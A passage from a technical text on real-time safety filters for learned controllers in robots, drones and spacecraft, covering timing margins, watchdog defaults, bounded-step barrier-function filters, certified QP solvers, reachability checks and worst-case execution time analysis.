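How large the margin must be, and whether the machine can afford it, is clearest in a simulated spacecraft approach by Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*. Their filter has up to 50 milliseconds to compute each command. A command that satisfies the barrier condition at the start of the computation may no longer satisfy it when it takes effect, because the spacecraft has moved. It must then stay safe for another 50 milliseconds while the filter computes its successor. The margin δ has to cover both intervals:

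(*a* + *b*)*T* + κ < δ < δ_max

Here *T* is the delay, κ is a small reserve, and *a* and *b* are upper limits on how fast the condition can worsen under the old and new commands. The upper limit δ_max is the largest margin the thrusters can provide in every safe state. In the simulation, *a* and *b* were both about 0.134, κ was 0.001 and δ_max was about 0.0163. The margin had to be more than 0.0144, and Ogri and colleagues chose 0.0153.

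The same figures give the filter a deadline of about 57 milliseconds. At that delay, the smallest sufficient margin reaches the largest possible one, and beyond it this method offers no guarantee. In the simulation, the barrier condition always held when the filter used the margin. A filter without the margin briefly violated the condition, although the spacecraft never left the safe set. The proof assumes that the filter receives the spacecraft's exact state and that its computing time has a known bound.

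A guard can avoid some of this caution by predicting where the machine will be. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) describe a filter that does this in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*. It stores the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect, simulates the machine under them, and applies the barrier condition to the state predicted for when the new command will act. They also simulated a self-balancing Segway that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. An ordinary barrier filter kept it there at 40 updates a second but failed at 20, and also failed when they added a 30-millisecond delay. A more cautious version, with a margin for uncertainty about the state, kept it within the limit.

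Prediction can't change what the machine does before the new command arrives. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) therefore has to assume that the commands already on their way are safe. The prediction also needs an accurate model and a known delay. If the guard takes one millisecond on some runs and five on others, the moment to predict isn't known in advance.

### Releasing every command at a fixed time

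The usual remedy is to hold every command until the guard's execution-time bound has passed. A guard with a bound of 5 milliseconds can store each result and release it exactly 5 milliseconds after the computation started. This turns a bounded execution time into a fixed latency with almost no jitter, so the prediction can be made for a single moment. The filter of Ogri and colleagues does this by holding any early result until the 50 milliseconds are over.

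Fixed read and write times also prevent a kind of timing anomaly in which one program finishing early makes the whole chain slower. Suppose a new sensor reading arrives 2 milliseconds into each control step, and the guard normally starts at 3 milliseconds because another program runs first. If that program finishes early and the guard starts at 1 millisecond, the guard reads the old value, and the new one waits until the next step. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) identifies varying read and write times as one of two causes of such anomalies.

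The drawback is that every run takes as long as the bound, so a guard that usually needs 1 millisecond always takes 5. This lengthens the average reaction time but not the worst case, which already included the 5 milliseconds. If the engineer can prove only a looser bound of 15 milliseconds for the same guard, every command waits that long.

A stricter convention, called logical execution time, releases each result at the start of the next period. Xu and colleagues point out that it separates the control design from the software's timing, as long as the actual delay never exceeds the period. An engineer can then move the guard to a faster processor without redesigning the controller. But with a period of 20 milliseconds, the 5 milliseconds listed for the guard in the table become 20, which raises the worst-case reaction time to 115 milliseconds. If the perception software and a planner follow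 the same convention, each adds a full period of its own. *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency* (2023) looks for schedules that reduce this delay.

### When the guard is late

Releasing a result at a fixed time works only if the result is ready by then. The bound may rest on a wrong assumption, the program may hang, or a message may get lost. The machine therefore needs an action it can take without a new command.

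A watchdog timer is a counter that runs independently of the program and triggers a fixed action unless the program resets it in time. Suppose the robot's brake controller normally receives a message every 20 milliseconds and brakes on its own if none arrives for 40 milliseconds. If the guard stalls for 150 milliseconds, the controller brakes 20 milliseconds after the missing message was due, so the stall adds 3 cm to the stopping distance instead of 23 cm. A shorter timeout would reduce the added distance further, but it would also stop the robot more often for harmless delays.

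A watchdog in the brake controller detects lost messages as well as a crashed guard. A timer on the guard's own processor can act sooner, but it fails if that processor fails. The timer's interrupt routine also needs a high enough priority that it doesn't wait behind other interrupts.

de Niza and colleagues built the timer into the guard's time budget. If the normal program may take a time *C* and the default command needs at most *E*, they reserve *C* + *E* and interrupt the program at *C*. For a guard with 5 milliseconds in total and a default that takes 0.1, the interruption would come at 4.9. The default code is short and verified, so only this small piece needs a reliable execution-time bound.

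They tested the method on a small drone that a person flew with a game controller. The guard checked each command with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to keep the drone inside a virtual fence. Z3's running time varied, and they never obtained a guaranteed worst case, even after speeding it up. When a check took too long, the timer made the drone hover, and it stayed inside the fence. As in Sha's sorting program, the timer removed the need to bound the slow part's running time. If the checks time out often, though, the drone will spend much of its time hovering.

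A late result is also a problem because the guard computed it from old sensor data. De Niza and colleagues let each application's designer decide whether to use or discard it. Discarding it is safer when the default has already changed the machine's course.

### Choosing a safe default

Hovering is a good default for a drone with room around it, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover. Sending zero isn't always safe either. A zero speed command makes the robot stop, but a zero motor torque command lets a raised arm fall or a Segway tip over. Even full braking fails if the robot is already too close to an obstacle.

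The default therefore has to be safe from every state that the guard allows, even after the delay before it takes effect. Before the guard passes a command, it must check that the default would still work if the next result never came. For the drone, de Niza and colleagues add the distance it can travel in one control period to the distance it needs to reverse course, and they turn it back when it comes that close to the fence. To allow for a missed period as well, they would have to count the distance traveled in one period twice.

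*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) describes a method that prepares the default in advance. The machine always has a complete safe trajectory, which follows the desired plan for a while and then leads to a set of states where a backup controller can keep the machine safe. A new trajectory replaces the old one only if it also ends in such a set. If the next computation is late, the machine can continue on its current trajectory.

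Holding the last safe command is simpler and smoother than switching to a default, but the guard may have approved that command for only one period. Driving at 1.5 m/s uses 3 cm of the free space ahead in 20 milliseconds and 26 cm in 170 milliseconds. A guard that relies on holding should check each command for the longest time it might stay in force and switch to another default after that. The margin in the spacecraft filter covers holding for one computation, since the old command must remain safe until the new one takes over.

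### Tolerating occasional misses

Many control engineers think it is too strict to require every run to meet its deadline. Xu and colleagues argue that execution times on modern hardware vary so much that a proven bound is hard to find, and that designing for it wastes capacity on cases that almost never happen. A late command may do no harm when a car is driving steadily down an empty road. They propose limiting how far the machine may stray from its ideal path, then working out which patterns of missed deadlines keep it within that limit.

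Such rules are called weakly hard constraints. A rule might require at least two of any three consecutive runs to be on time, or forbid two misses in a row. *REPOSE* (2026) uses tolerated misses to make room for security checks that would otherwise overload the processor.

Xu and colleagues tried this on a model of a small racing car whose controller ran every 20 milliseconds. When a run was late, the system stopped it and sent zero. They allowed a deviation of 0.01 from the ideal path. The deviation could not exceed 0.0070 with at most one miss in a row, but their bound rose to 0.0169 with two, although the bound is conservative and the true deviation may be smaller. The car's control remained stable in both cases, so stability alone did not show that the car would stay within the limit. The model was a linear approximation of driving almost straight ahead.

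Across four such models, holding the last command usually kept the machine closer to its path than sending zero. Letting a late run finish and skipping the next one was never the best choice. However, these were ordinary controllers following a path, and for a guard near an obstacle, the last command may be the one that leads to a collision.

Testing only a few miss patterns can greatly underestimate the maximum deviation. In another example, Xu and colleagues sampled two patterns and found a maximum deviation of 0.0482, but further sampling found one of 0.3157. They use sampling to search for promising schedules faster, then verify the chosen one with a method that covers every case.

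The argument for tolerating misses is weaker for guards than for controllers. A guard matters most when the machine is close to the edge of the safe set, which is also where a late command does the most harm. Allowing no more than one miss in a row also requires someone to prove or enforce that limit. If the cause of a slow run persists, such as another program overloading the memory, the next run is likely to be slow too.

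A designer can still allow for a few missed deadlines by leaving extra stopping distance. Each missed control step adds 20 milliseconds to the robot's reaction time and 3 cm to its stopping distance. With a reaction time of 100 milliseconds and a limit of 158 milliseconds, the robot can miss two steps in a row but not three. The brakes must be acting by 158 milliseconds even if the third result never arrives, so the watchdog must fire early enough for the stop command to reach the brakes and for the brakes to respond.

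## Choosing a check with a fixed number of steps

A guard's execution time is bounded only if the number of steps in its check is bounded. The simplest checks take a few comparisons, but they have to be very cautious or they miss real dangers. More elaborate checks allow more of the learned controller's proposed actions, but they take more steps, and some have no known maximum number of steps.

| Check | Steps per command | Memory | Caution | What the designer must know |
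|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | Two comparisons per actuator | The limits and the last command | High, if the limits must be safe everywhere | The worst situation the machine can meet |
| Membership of a precomputed safe set | One weighted sum per face of the set | One row of numbers per face | Low inside the set, abrupt at its edge | A model of the machine |
| Closed-form filter | One formula | A few numbers | Lowest possible for one condition | A model and a barrier function |
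| Finite-step filter | At most one pass per actuator | A few numbers per actuator | The same, with actuator limits | The same, plus the limits |
| Precomputed quadratic program (QP) | A search through regions, then one formula | Grows quickly with the size of the problem | Lowest possible for several conditions | A linear model that stays the same |
| QP solver with a certified iteration count | A fixed number of long iterations | A few matrices | The same, within a tolerance | A model and barrier functions, which may change while running |
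| Reachability within a time budget | As many passes as fit | Small | High, less so with more time | A model, its errors and the position of obstacles |
| General nonlinear solver | No useful maximum | Varies | Potentially the lowest | A detailed model |

### Limits and precomputed sets

A range limit caps the command, and a rate limit caps how fast it can change. If a robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and may accelerate at up to 1 m/s², a guard that runs every 20 milliseconds lets the speed command rise by at most 0.02 m/s per step. These checks take little computation, but their limits don't depend on the surroundings. A speed of 1.5 m/s is fine in an empty hall but dangerous 10 cm from a shelf, so a guard that only limits speed has to hold the robot to a speed that is safe near the shelf, even in the hall.

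A precomputed safe set takes the machine's state into account. The designer computes in advance a set of states from which some allowed command always keeps the machine in the set. The guard then checks that the proposed command leads to a state in the set. If the set has flat faces, the guard computes a weighted sum of the state variables for each face and compares it with a limit. These sums use the same multiply-accumulate operations as an audio filter. A set with 200 faces and ten state variables needs 2,000 operations, as many as the 2,000-tap filter.

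Finding the set is the hard part. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) tried to compute one for a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables. A standard method had not finished after 24 hours, while an approximation built from zonotopes, symmetric shapes that need few numbers to describe, took about a second. The approximate set lies inside the largest possible one, so the filter restricts the controller somewhat more than necessary.

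### The closest safe command

For a single safety condition, a safety filter can find the closest safe command with one formula.

Let *u* be the command, with one number per actuator, and let *u*_des be the learned controller's proposal. The condition has the form *a*·*u* ≥ *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the measured state. The filter has to minimise |*u* − *u*_des|² under this condition. If the proposal already satisfies it, the closest safe command is the proposal itself. Otherwise the closest safe command lies on the flat boundary *a*·*u* = *b*, and the shortest way from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction of *a*. So *u* = *u*_des + *ta* for some number *t*. Putting this into *a*·*u* = *b* gives *t* = (*b* − *a*·*u*_des)/|*a*|². One formula covers both cases:

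*u* = *u*_des + max(0, *b* − *a*·*u*_des) · *a*/|*a*|²

(If *a* is zero, no command has any influence on the condition at that moment, and the guard can only check whether *b* ≤ 0.)

The values of *a* and *b* come from the barrier function. Suppose a robot has a front and a rear brake, with commands *u*₁ and *u*₂ between 0 and 1. At full strength, the front brake slows it by 2 m/s² and the rear brake by 1 m/s², so its deceleration is 2*u*₁ + *u*₂, which is at most 3 m/s². Let *d* be the distance to an obstacle minus the distance the robot covers during its reaction time. The robot can stop before the obstacle if its speed *v* is at most √(6*d*), so a suitable barrier function is *h* = √(6*d*) − *v*, the margin below that speed.

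Braking raises *h* because it lowers *v*. Getting closer lowers *h* at a rate of 3*v*/√(6*d*), because the permitted speed falls. If *h* may fall no faster than α times *h*, with α at 1 per second, the condition on the brakes is

2*u*₁ + *u*₂ ≥ 3*v*/√(6*d*) − *h*

At 1.5 m/s and 0.75 m, the permitted speed is 2.12 m/s and *h* is 0.62, so *b* = 2.12 − 0.62 = 1.5. Suppose the learned controller proposes half the front brake and no rear brake, (0.5, 0). That gives a deceleration of 1.0, which is 0.5 too little. Since |*a*|² = 2² + 1² = 5, the filter adds 0.5/5 = 0.1 times (2, 1) and sends (0.7, 0.1), which gives a deceleration of exactly 1.5. Once *a* and *b* are known, the calculation takes six multiplications, a division and a comparison, whatever the numbers are.

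### Actuator limits and a second condition

The formula stops working a little closer to the obstacle. At 0.47 m, *b* is 2.5 and the same proposal falls short by 1.5, so the formula gives (1.1, 0.3), but the front brake can't go above 1. If the guard cuts the command to (1, 0.3), the deceleration is 2.3, which is too little, even though 70 per cent of the rear brake's strength is unused.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) describes a method that passes the shortfall on to the other actuators. In the example, the method fixes the front brake at 1 and applies the formula again to what is left. At that setting the front brake supplies 2, so the rear brake has to supply 0.5, and the answer is (1, 0.5).

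The method finishes quickly because it has only one condition to satisfy. Every actuator moves in the direction that helps, and one that reaches its limit can stay there. Each pass either finds the answer or fixes at least one more actuator at its limit, so *n* actuators need at most *n* passes. If the proposal lies outside the actuator limits, a second version of the method handles at most 2*n* events, where an event is an actuator reaching or leaving a limit. Rate limits can be included as tighter limits around the previous command. The mathematics is decades old and comes from a knapsack problem in optimisation.

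Before the first pass, the method checks whether any allowed command can satisfy the condition by adding up the most that each actuator can contribute. For the two brakes, the total is 3. If someone steps out 0.3 m ahead of the robot, *b* is about 3.5, so no allowed command satisfies the condition and the problem is infeasible. The original formula would give no warning and, after cutting the front brake to 1, would apply the rear brake at only half strength. The best remaining command is to apply both brakes at full strength, though the robot would still hit the person at about 0.67 m/s.

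In the brake example, having a safe command now guarantees one at the next step, as long as the model is right and nothing new appears, because *h* includes the brakes' real limit and *b* can't exceed 3 while *h* is zero or more. A barrier function chosen without regard to the actuators doesn't give this guarantee, so there may be a safe command at one step and none at the next.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the method on 2,560 random problems with 4 to 32 actuators. The version that counts events solved all 1,920 feasible problems and identified all 640 infeasible ones. With 32 actuators, it needed at most 39 of a possible 64 events. One of MATLAB's general QP solvers failed on seven feasible problems, all close to the limit of what the actuators could do. Such problems are most likely to arise in an emergency.

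They also simulated an aircraft whose autopilot was set to raise the nose to an angle of attack of 0.39 radians, above the limit of 0.24. Without the filter, the angle reached 0.41. With it, the angle stayed within the limit at every sample, and the filter changed 1,088 of the 2,200 commands.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because a computer works with a limited number of digits and a condition that just fails can appear to hold. Autenrieb and colleagues propose checking the final command separately with arithmetic that always rounds towards caution. This check gives one of three verdicts: certainly safe, certainly infeasible, or unresolved. A guard has to reject an unresolved command. Autenrieb and colleagues also state that limiting the number of passes does not bound execution time, which depends on the compiled program and the processor.

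This method also fails when there is a second safety condition. Suppose the wheels skid if the front brake command exceeds the rear one by more than 0.4. At 0.75 m the first formula gave (0.7, 0.1), a difference of 0.6. Applying the same formula to the skid condition gives (0.6, 0.2), but the deceleration is then 1.4, which violates the first condition. Solving both conditions together gives the right answer, about (0.63, 0.23).

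*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) covers any number of conditions. It gives one formula for each combination of conditions that could be tight, meaning that the answer only just satisfies them, and a test for whether that combination is the right one. Two conditions have four combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have over a million. Having few actuators can greatly reduce the number to test. With two actuators, at most two independent conditions can be tight at once, so twenty conditions leave 211 combinations. In the paper's timings, testing every combination was faster than a standard QP solver when there were many actuators and few conditions, and slower in the opposite case.

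The right combination rarely changes from one step to the next, so Mestres and colleagues try the previous one first. In an aircraft simulation, only 8 of 3,000 steps needed the full search. Trying the previous combination first greatly reduces the average computation but doesn't lower the guard's worst-case bound, which still has to cover the full search.

### A filter solved in advance

An engineer can also do the optimization before the machine runs. If the model and the conditions are linear, the filter's possible inputs divide into flat-sided regions, and in each region a single linear formula gives the best command. While the machine runs, the guard only has to find the region that contains the current input and evaluate that region's formula.

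Wabersich and colleagues, who work at Bosch, did this for an electric motor turning at a constant 1,000 revolutions per minute. Every 150 microseconds, a controller sets two voltages, and the filter has to keep two currents within limits. The safe set is therefore a polygon in the plane of the two currents. They turned it into a barrier function by scaling. Let γ be the factor by which the polygon has to shrink or grow for its edge to pass through the present state, and let *h* = 1 − γ. Then *h* is 1 at zero current, 0 on the edge and negative outside. The filter requires

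*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *s*) · *h*(now)

where *s* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *s* = 1 the currents may go straight to the edge in one step, as with a plain set check. With *s* = 0.2 they may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin per step, so from *h* = 0.5 they can fall no lower than 0.4.

The filter's output depends on the two currents, the two proposed voltages and *h*. Solving the problem for all possible values of these inputs produced 127 regions. On a dSPACE 1007, a computer for testing control systems, an evaluation took 14.5 microseconds on average with *s* = 1 and 23.7 with *s* = 0.5. The stated worst case over all regions is 28.04 microseconds, which leaves 121.96 of the 150 for reading the sensors and setting the voltages. The proposed voltages jumped during the test, and lower values of *s* made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly.

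The worst-case figure comes from a sound argument about the number of steps, because there are only 127 regions and each requires a known calculation. Wabersich and colleagues call the figure theoretical and conclude that the execution time is deterministic. They don't describe how they allowed for the board's caches or for interrupts, so the figure bounds execution time only if each calculation always takes the same time. In theory, a version of the filter also brings the state back if it leaves the safe set, but the experiment didn't test this because the motor's currents never left the set.

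This approach suits small, unchanging problems. A motor at a different speed follows different equations and would need a new set of regions. Each region needs its own boundaries and its own formula, which has about a dozen coefficients for this motor. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of variables. For the ten-variable pendulum chain, Wabersich and colleagues went back to solving the QP at every step.

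When even a QP takes too long, they suggest training a neural network to approximate γ. They tried this in a simulation of a car's steering, not on the motor. The network had two layers of 2,048 neurons and learned from a million examples. At each step, the guard evaluated the network for 128 possible steering angles and picked a suitable one. This took 5.47 milliseconds, against 5.95 for the exact filter. The main advantage over the exact filter is less the small gain in speed than the fixed amount of work, since there are no loops whose length depends on the data.

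A check with a fixed number of steps can still require a lot of computation. A network of this size has over four million weights, so evaluating it 128 times requires more than 500 million multiply-accumulates. A second actuator with the same grid would raise the number of candidates from 128 to 16,384.

The guarantee is also weaker. The exact filter keeps the state inside the safe set, while the approximation only guarantees that the state ends up within some distance of it, and that distance depends on the network's largest error. The guard's safety therefore depends on how well someone has verified the trained network inside it. They have to bound its error for every state that can occur, for example by testing a fine grid of states and proving that the network's output can't change much between them.

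Small processors can run guards of this kind. Kamaldar (2026), in *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation*, generates code for filters whose barrier function is a neural network and runs it on an ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller. A filter computes *a* and *b* from the rate at which *h* changes as the machine moves. The usual method of finding this rate for a network stores values for every layer. Kamaldar's code calculates the rate as it evaluates the network, and needs at most four numbers per neuron of the widest layer, plus a few single variables. For a layer of 64 neurons that is about a kilobyte, however many layers the network has. The code also never requests memory while running, which would complicate timing analysis. It was slower than the usual method in three experiments. Kamaldar does not address whether the trained barrier function is correct.

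### A solver with a known number of iterations

Some filters have too many conditions for a formula and too many variables for a table of regions. They need a solver that runs at every control step, and its number of iterations usually depends on the data. Active-set methods, which start with a guess about which conditions are tight and then revise it, are often fast but can need exponentially many iterations in the worst case.

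Nearly all solvers let the user cap the number of iterations. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, call this cheating, because a solver that stops early returns an answer of unknown quality. In a guard, that answer may be an unsafe command.

Their solver, EIQP, is an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the limits. Two quantities measure how far it still has to go. One is the error in the equations that define a solution, and the other is a gap that closes only at the best answer. In EIQP both shrink at every iteration by exactly the same factor, 1 − 0.414213/√(*n*+1), where *n* is the number of inequality conditions. The program also rescales each problem first, so that neither quantity starts above *n* + 1. The number of iterations that brings both down to a tolerance ε is then

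*N* = ⌈ log((*n*+1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(*n*+1)) ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The formula doesn't depend on the sensor readings, so an engineer can calculate *N* before switching on the machine.

The two-brake problem has five conditions: one for safety, and a lower and an upper limit for each brake. With a tolerance of one millionth, EIQP takes 85 iterations, each of which solves six linear equations. The finite-step method needs at most two passes. EIQP is worth the extra computation when there is also a skid condition, or when the guard plans several steps ahead. Its iteration count also grows slowly with the number of conditions. A problem with 99 conditions takes 436 iterations, though each one takes much longer.

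EIQP can also detect an infeasible problem, using two extra variables, τ and κ. If a solution exists, only κ shrinks towards zero; otherwise, only τ does. After the last iteration, the program compares them. If τ is smaller, it reports that no command satisfies all the conditions, so that a backup controller can take over. Detecting infeasibility takes as many iterations as finding a solution, so the engineer can reserve the same amount of time for either outcome, plus whatever the backup needs.

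Wu and colleagues generated random problems with contradictory conditions, a hundred at each level of numerical difficulty, and EIQP detected all of them. Two widely used solvers missed some, and one of them, OSQP, still missed some with up to 500,000 iterations. In a cruise-control simulation, Wu and colleagues cut the car's maximum braking from 0.4 to 0.375 times gravity, and EIQP reported that the problem had become infeasible.

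Another common way to deal with infeasible problems is to add a slack variable, which lets the filter break a condition in return for a penalty. Mestres and colleagues used one in their aircraft simulation. The filter then always has an answer, but that answer may break a safety condition, and the guard won't detect this unless it also checks the size of the slack.

EIQP's answer is accurate only to within the tolerance, so the resulting command can slightly violate a condition. In an aircraft example with a much stricter tolerance, small violations still appeared once the controller planned 15 or more steps ahead. A guard should therefore keep a margin larger than the solver's error.

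The word "certified" also calls for caution, because Wu and colleagues prove the number of iterations but not the execution time. For the time, they suggest running the program once on the chosen processor and expect the same result for every problem of that size. One run gives only an observed time, and in their own cruise-control test the standard deviation of the times was about an eighth of the average.

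### Predicting the motion within a time budget

All these filters depend on a safe set or barrier function worked out in advance. A guard without one can use reachability analysis during operation to compute a set containing every state the machine could be in over, say, the next second. If the set touches no obstacle, the command is safe for that second.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, fitted such a guard to a one-tenth-scale model racing car. The program covers the car's possible positions with boxes, starting with ten. The boxes are always too big, so they may touch a wall that the car would miss. If time remains, the program halves the time step and starts again with twice as many smaller boxes. It stops when the next pass, estimated at twice the length of the last, would exceed its budget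 of 10 or 25 milliseconds. More time therefore makes the guard less cautious, but running out of time does not make it unsafe, provided it uses only finished passes.

In practice, the program sometimes exceeded its time budget under ordinary Linux, though in fewer than 2 per cent of checks. Musau and colleagues had chosen to fit in as many passes as possible and accept an occasional overrun.

They also had to accept a very cautious check. The program assumes that the steering stays fixed for a whole second, although the learned controller picks a new angle 20 times a second. On a real track that was mostly less than a metre wide, nearly any fixed angle led to a wall. The 80 runs there had no collisions, but the learned controllers drove for only 9 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the controller and settings. In simulation, 1,440 runs with obstacles produced 93 collisions. Nobody had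 verified the backup controller, so the guard could hand over to it in a state from which every path led to a crash.

To drop the assumption about steering, the guard would have to predict what the learned controller will do next. One of the controllers steered using camera images, and Musau and colleagues saw no clear way to generate those images for positions the car had not yet reached.

A guard can avoid this problem by predicting the backup controller instead. Llanes, Abate and Coogan did this for two small drones in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*. Their guard computes where the drones could end up if the backup took over now, and passes a command only if the backup could still bring them to a known safe set. The guard never has to model the learned controller, so that controller can work from images. If the filter's QP is infeasible, the guard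 applies the backup command. When an unsafe controller ordered both drones to the same point, they stayed a safe distance apart.

The number of barrier function evaluations is fixed here but doubles with each added state variable, because the guard describes the possible states by a box and evaluates the function at every corner. With eight variables the box has 256 corners, and the guard examines nine moments in the coming second, for a total of 2,304 evaluations. With twenty variables there would be over nine million. The drones flew in a single vertical plane, which kept the number of variables at eight. The guarantee also covers only the disturbances the designer allowed for, and in this experiment the largest allowed acceleration error was 0.0001 m/s², far less than a light gust would cause. For the last step, Llanes and colleagues used an ordinary QP solver without a certified iteration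 count.

General nonlinear solvers accept almost any model and any condition. They typically solve a simpler approximation of the problem near the current guess, and repeat. The number of repetitions usually has no useful limit, and the solver may converge to a poor answer or fail to find a safe command that exists. Doing only one repetition per control step turns the problem back into a QP, whose data change at every step. An iteration count that depends only on the size of the problem, like EIQP's, still holds, but the result is a solution to the approximation. Without a fixed iteration count, the solver needs a timer and a default action, like the logic solver that de Niza and colleagues used on their drone.

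### Requirements that no such check can cover

Every check in the table relies on accurate inputs and an accurate model of the machine. Musau and colleagues, for example, gave their guard the position of every traffic cone in advance. The brake example assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s². On a wet floor it might be 2 m/s², and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would then need 0.56 m to stop, but the guard allows only 0.375 m. The verified arithmetic of Autenrieb and colleagues wouldn't prevent this error, because it applies only to the numbers the filter receives.

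Other requirements involve things no sensor measures. This matters most for robots that take instructions in words and work from camera images. Some instructions translate well into conditions on the robot's state. "Stay out of the kitchen" becomes a region on a map, and "don't spill the coffee" becomes a limit on tilt and acceleration. Even a rule about time, such as returning within ten minutes, becomes such a condition if the designer adds a clock to the state.

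The instruction "Bring the patient in bed 3 her medicine" can't be expressed entirely in terms of position and speed, because they don't establish whether the robot has picked up the right box. Another neural network could read the label and pass its answer to the guard. Comparing that answer with the prescription takes only a few steps, so its running time is easy to bound. The guarantee would cover the comparison but not the reading, so if the network misreads the label on the wrong box as the prescribed medicine, the guard will approve the delivery within its time limit.

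## Computing the execution-time bound on a simple processor

On a processor without caches, an engineer can sometimes calculate a guard's execution-time bound on paper. Suppose a guard accepts a command only if the command satisfies 64 linear inequalities, one for each face of a precomputed safe set. Each inequality compares a weighted sum of eight numbers, six from the sensors and two from the proposed command, with a limit. If the processor completes one multiply-accumulate per cycle and needs four more cycles to fetch the limit, subtract it and record the result, each test takes 12 cycles. The 64 tests take 768 cycles, and choosing between the proposed command and a backup takes another 50. The total is 818 cycles, or 8.18 microseconds at 100 MHz. The time limit for the warehouse robot's guard was 5 milliseconds, about 600 times as long.

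This calculation is based on the source code, but the processor runs machine code, which a compiler may have rearranged. Static timing analysis obtains a bound from the machine code without running it. The analyser identifies the possible paths through the code, sets an upper bound on the number of passes through each loop and on the time each piece of code takes, and finds the slowest path.

*Worst-Case Execution Time Analysis for Digital Signal Processors* (Holsti, Långbacka and Saarinen, 2000) describes an analyser of this kind called Bound-T. Space Systems Finland was developing it for the European Space Agency, mainly for the TSC-21020E, a spacecraft version of Analog Devices' ADSP-21020 signal processor. The developers wanted execution times early in a project, when the test equipment and simulators needed for measurements often don't exist yet.

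### Recovering the control-flow graph

A control-flow graph shows the routes through a program. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that the processor always enters at the first instruction and leaves at the last. Each edge is a possible move from one block to the next. On most processors, an analyser can find the edges by looking for jumps, calls and returns.

An analyser that finds loops by looking only for jump instructions would miss the zero-overhead loops on the 21020. Analog Devices' *ADSP-21020/21010 User's Manual* (1993) describes an instruction, DO UNTIL, that sits at the top of a loop and specifies the loop's last instruction and the stopping condition. The hardware stores both and jumps back by itself after each pass, so the loop has no jump instruction at its end. The analyser would therefore count only one inequality test and calculate that the guard finishes in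 12 + 50 = 62 cycles.

The pipeline adds a second complication. The processor fetches one instruction while it decodes the previous one and executes the one before that. It therefore has to determine whether to repeat a loop while executing the instruction two places before the loop's last. Some jumps also take effect only after the processor has executed the two instructions that follow them. Holsti and colleagues point out that these delayed jumps can interact with loops, so an instruction's address is not enough to determine what the processor will do next. Bound-T also tracks the contents of the three pipeline stages and which loops are active. In the later description by Wilhelm and colleagues, a node in Bound-T's graph typically represents a state of the pipeline, not just a place in the program.

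Bound-T worked from machine code, so the programming language didn't matter. Programmers often wrote parts of DSP software in assembly language, and Bound-T could analyse those parts too.

### Bounding the loops

An analyser cannot compute a program's execution-time bound unless it knows the maximum number of iterations of every loop. Because of the halting problem, no analyser can find this maximum for all loops. Kirner and Puschner, in *Classification of WCET Analysis Techniques*, describe two ways round this: restrict the language so that programmers can write only analysable code, or let programmers supply the missing facts.

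Holsti and colleagues designed Bound-T to find automatically how many times counter-based loops can repeat. Such a loop, like the guard's loop over 64 inequalities, changes a counter by the same amount on every pass and stops when the counter goes beyond a constant limit. The analyser describes each instruction as a relation between the values before and after it, such as "*i* becomes *i* + 1", and combines these relations into one for the whole loop body. It then checks whether some variable always changes by a constant. The relations use Presburger arithmetic, which allows whole numbers to be added and compared but not multiplied together. A program can decide whether any statement in this arithmetic is true.

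In 2000, this part of Bound-T existed only as a design that the developers had tested by hand. The later version that Wilhelm and colleagues describe could bound some counter-based loops, including those whose counter changes by a varying amount, as long as the range of possible amounts excludes zero. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and rises by one, two or three on each pass, and the loop stops once the counter reaches or passes 64, the loop makes at most 64 passes.

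Binary search is a common loop that doesn't fit this pattern. A guard might use it to look up the permitted speed for a given distance in a sorted table of 100 entries. The program keeps a marker at each end of the part of the table it still has to search. On each pass it looks at the entry midway between them and moves one marker just past that entry. Neither marker moves by a constant amount, and one may not move for several passes. The program also finds the midpoint by division, which Bound-T's loop analysis did not cover even in the later version.

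Each pass removes the middle entry and at least half of the others. At most 50 entries remain after the first pass, then 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0, so seven passes are always enough. The programmer writes this limit in a separate file as an assertion, "loop repeats <=7 times", which Bound-T uses without checking.

Kirner and Puschner warn that an incorrect assertion can make the bound too low. If someone later doubles the table to 200 entries, the search can take eight passes, but the assertion in the file will still be seven. A compiler can also change a loop after the programmer has counted its passes. For example, if it merged the loop over 64 inequalities with an inner loop over eight variables, the new loop would make 512 passes, and an assertion of 64 would be too low. The hardware can also add passes. On the 21020, a one-instruction loop that stops on a condition other than its counter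 runs three more times after the condition becomes true.

Newer analysers can bound more loops without help. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes an extension to the Clang compiler that bounded 142 of the 220 loops in a standard set of test programs. It recognises loops that repeatedly divide or multiply a variable by a constant, so that the number of passes grows only logarithmically with the starting value or limit. But for a recursive lookup in a table of 256 entries, it found only a bound proportional to the table's size, which is safe but far too high.

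The tool can also produce a certificate, a detailed proof of the bound that a separate small program can check. Dall'Olio used a computer proof system to show that this checker never accepts a false bound, even if the main analyser has an error. In the same tests, the checker accepted certificates for 161 of the 165 functions the tool bounded. The guarantee still depends on a correct translation from C or C++ into the simplified program that the certificate covers. The bounds are also in abstract units, not processor cycles, so checking a deadline in microseconds still requires analysing the machine code.

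### Timing each block

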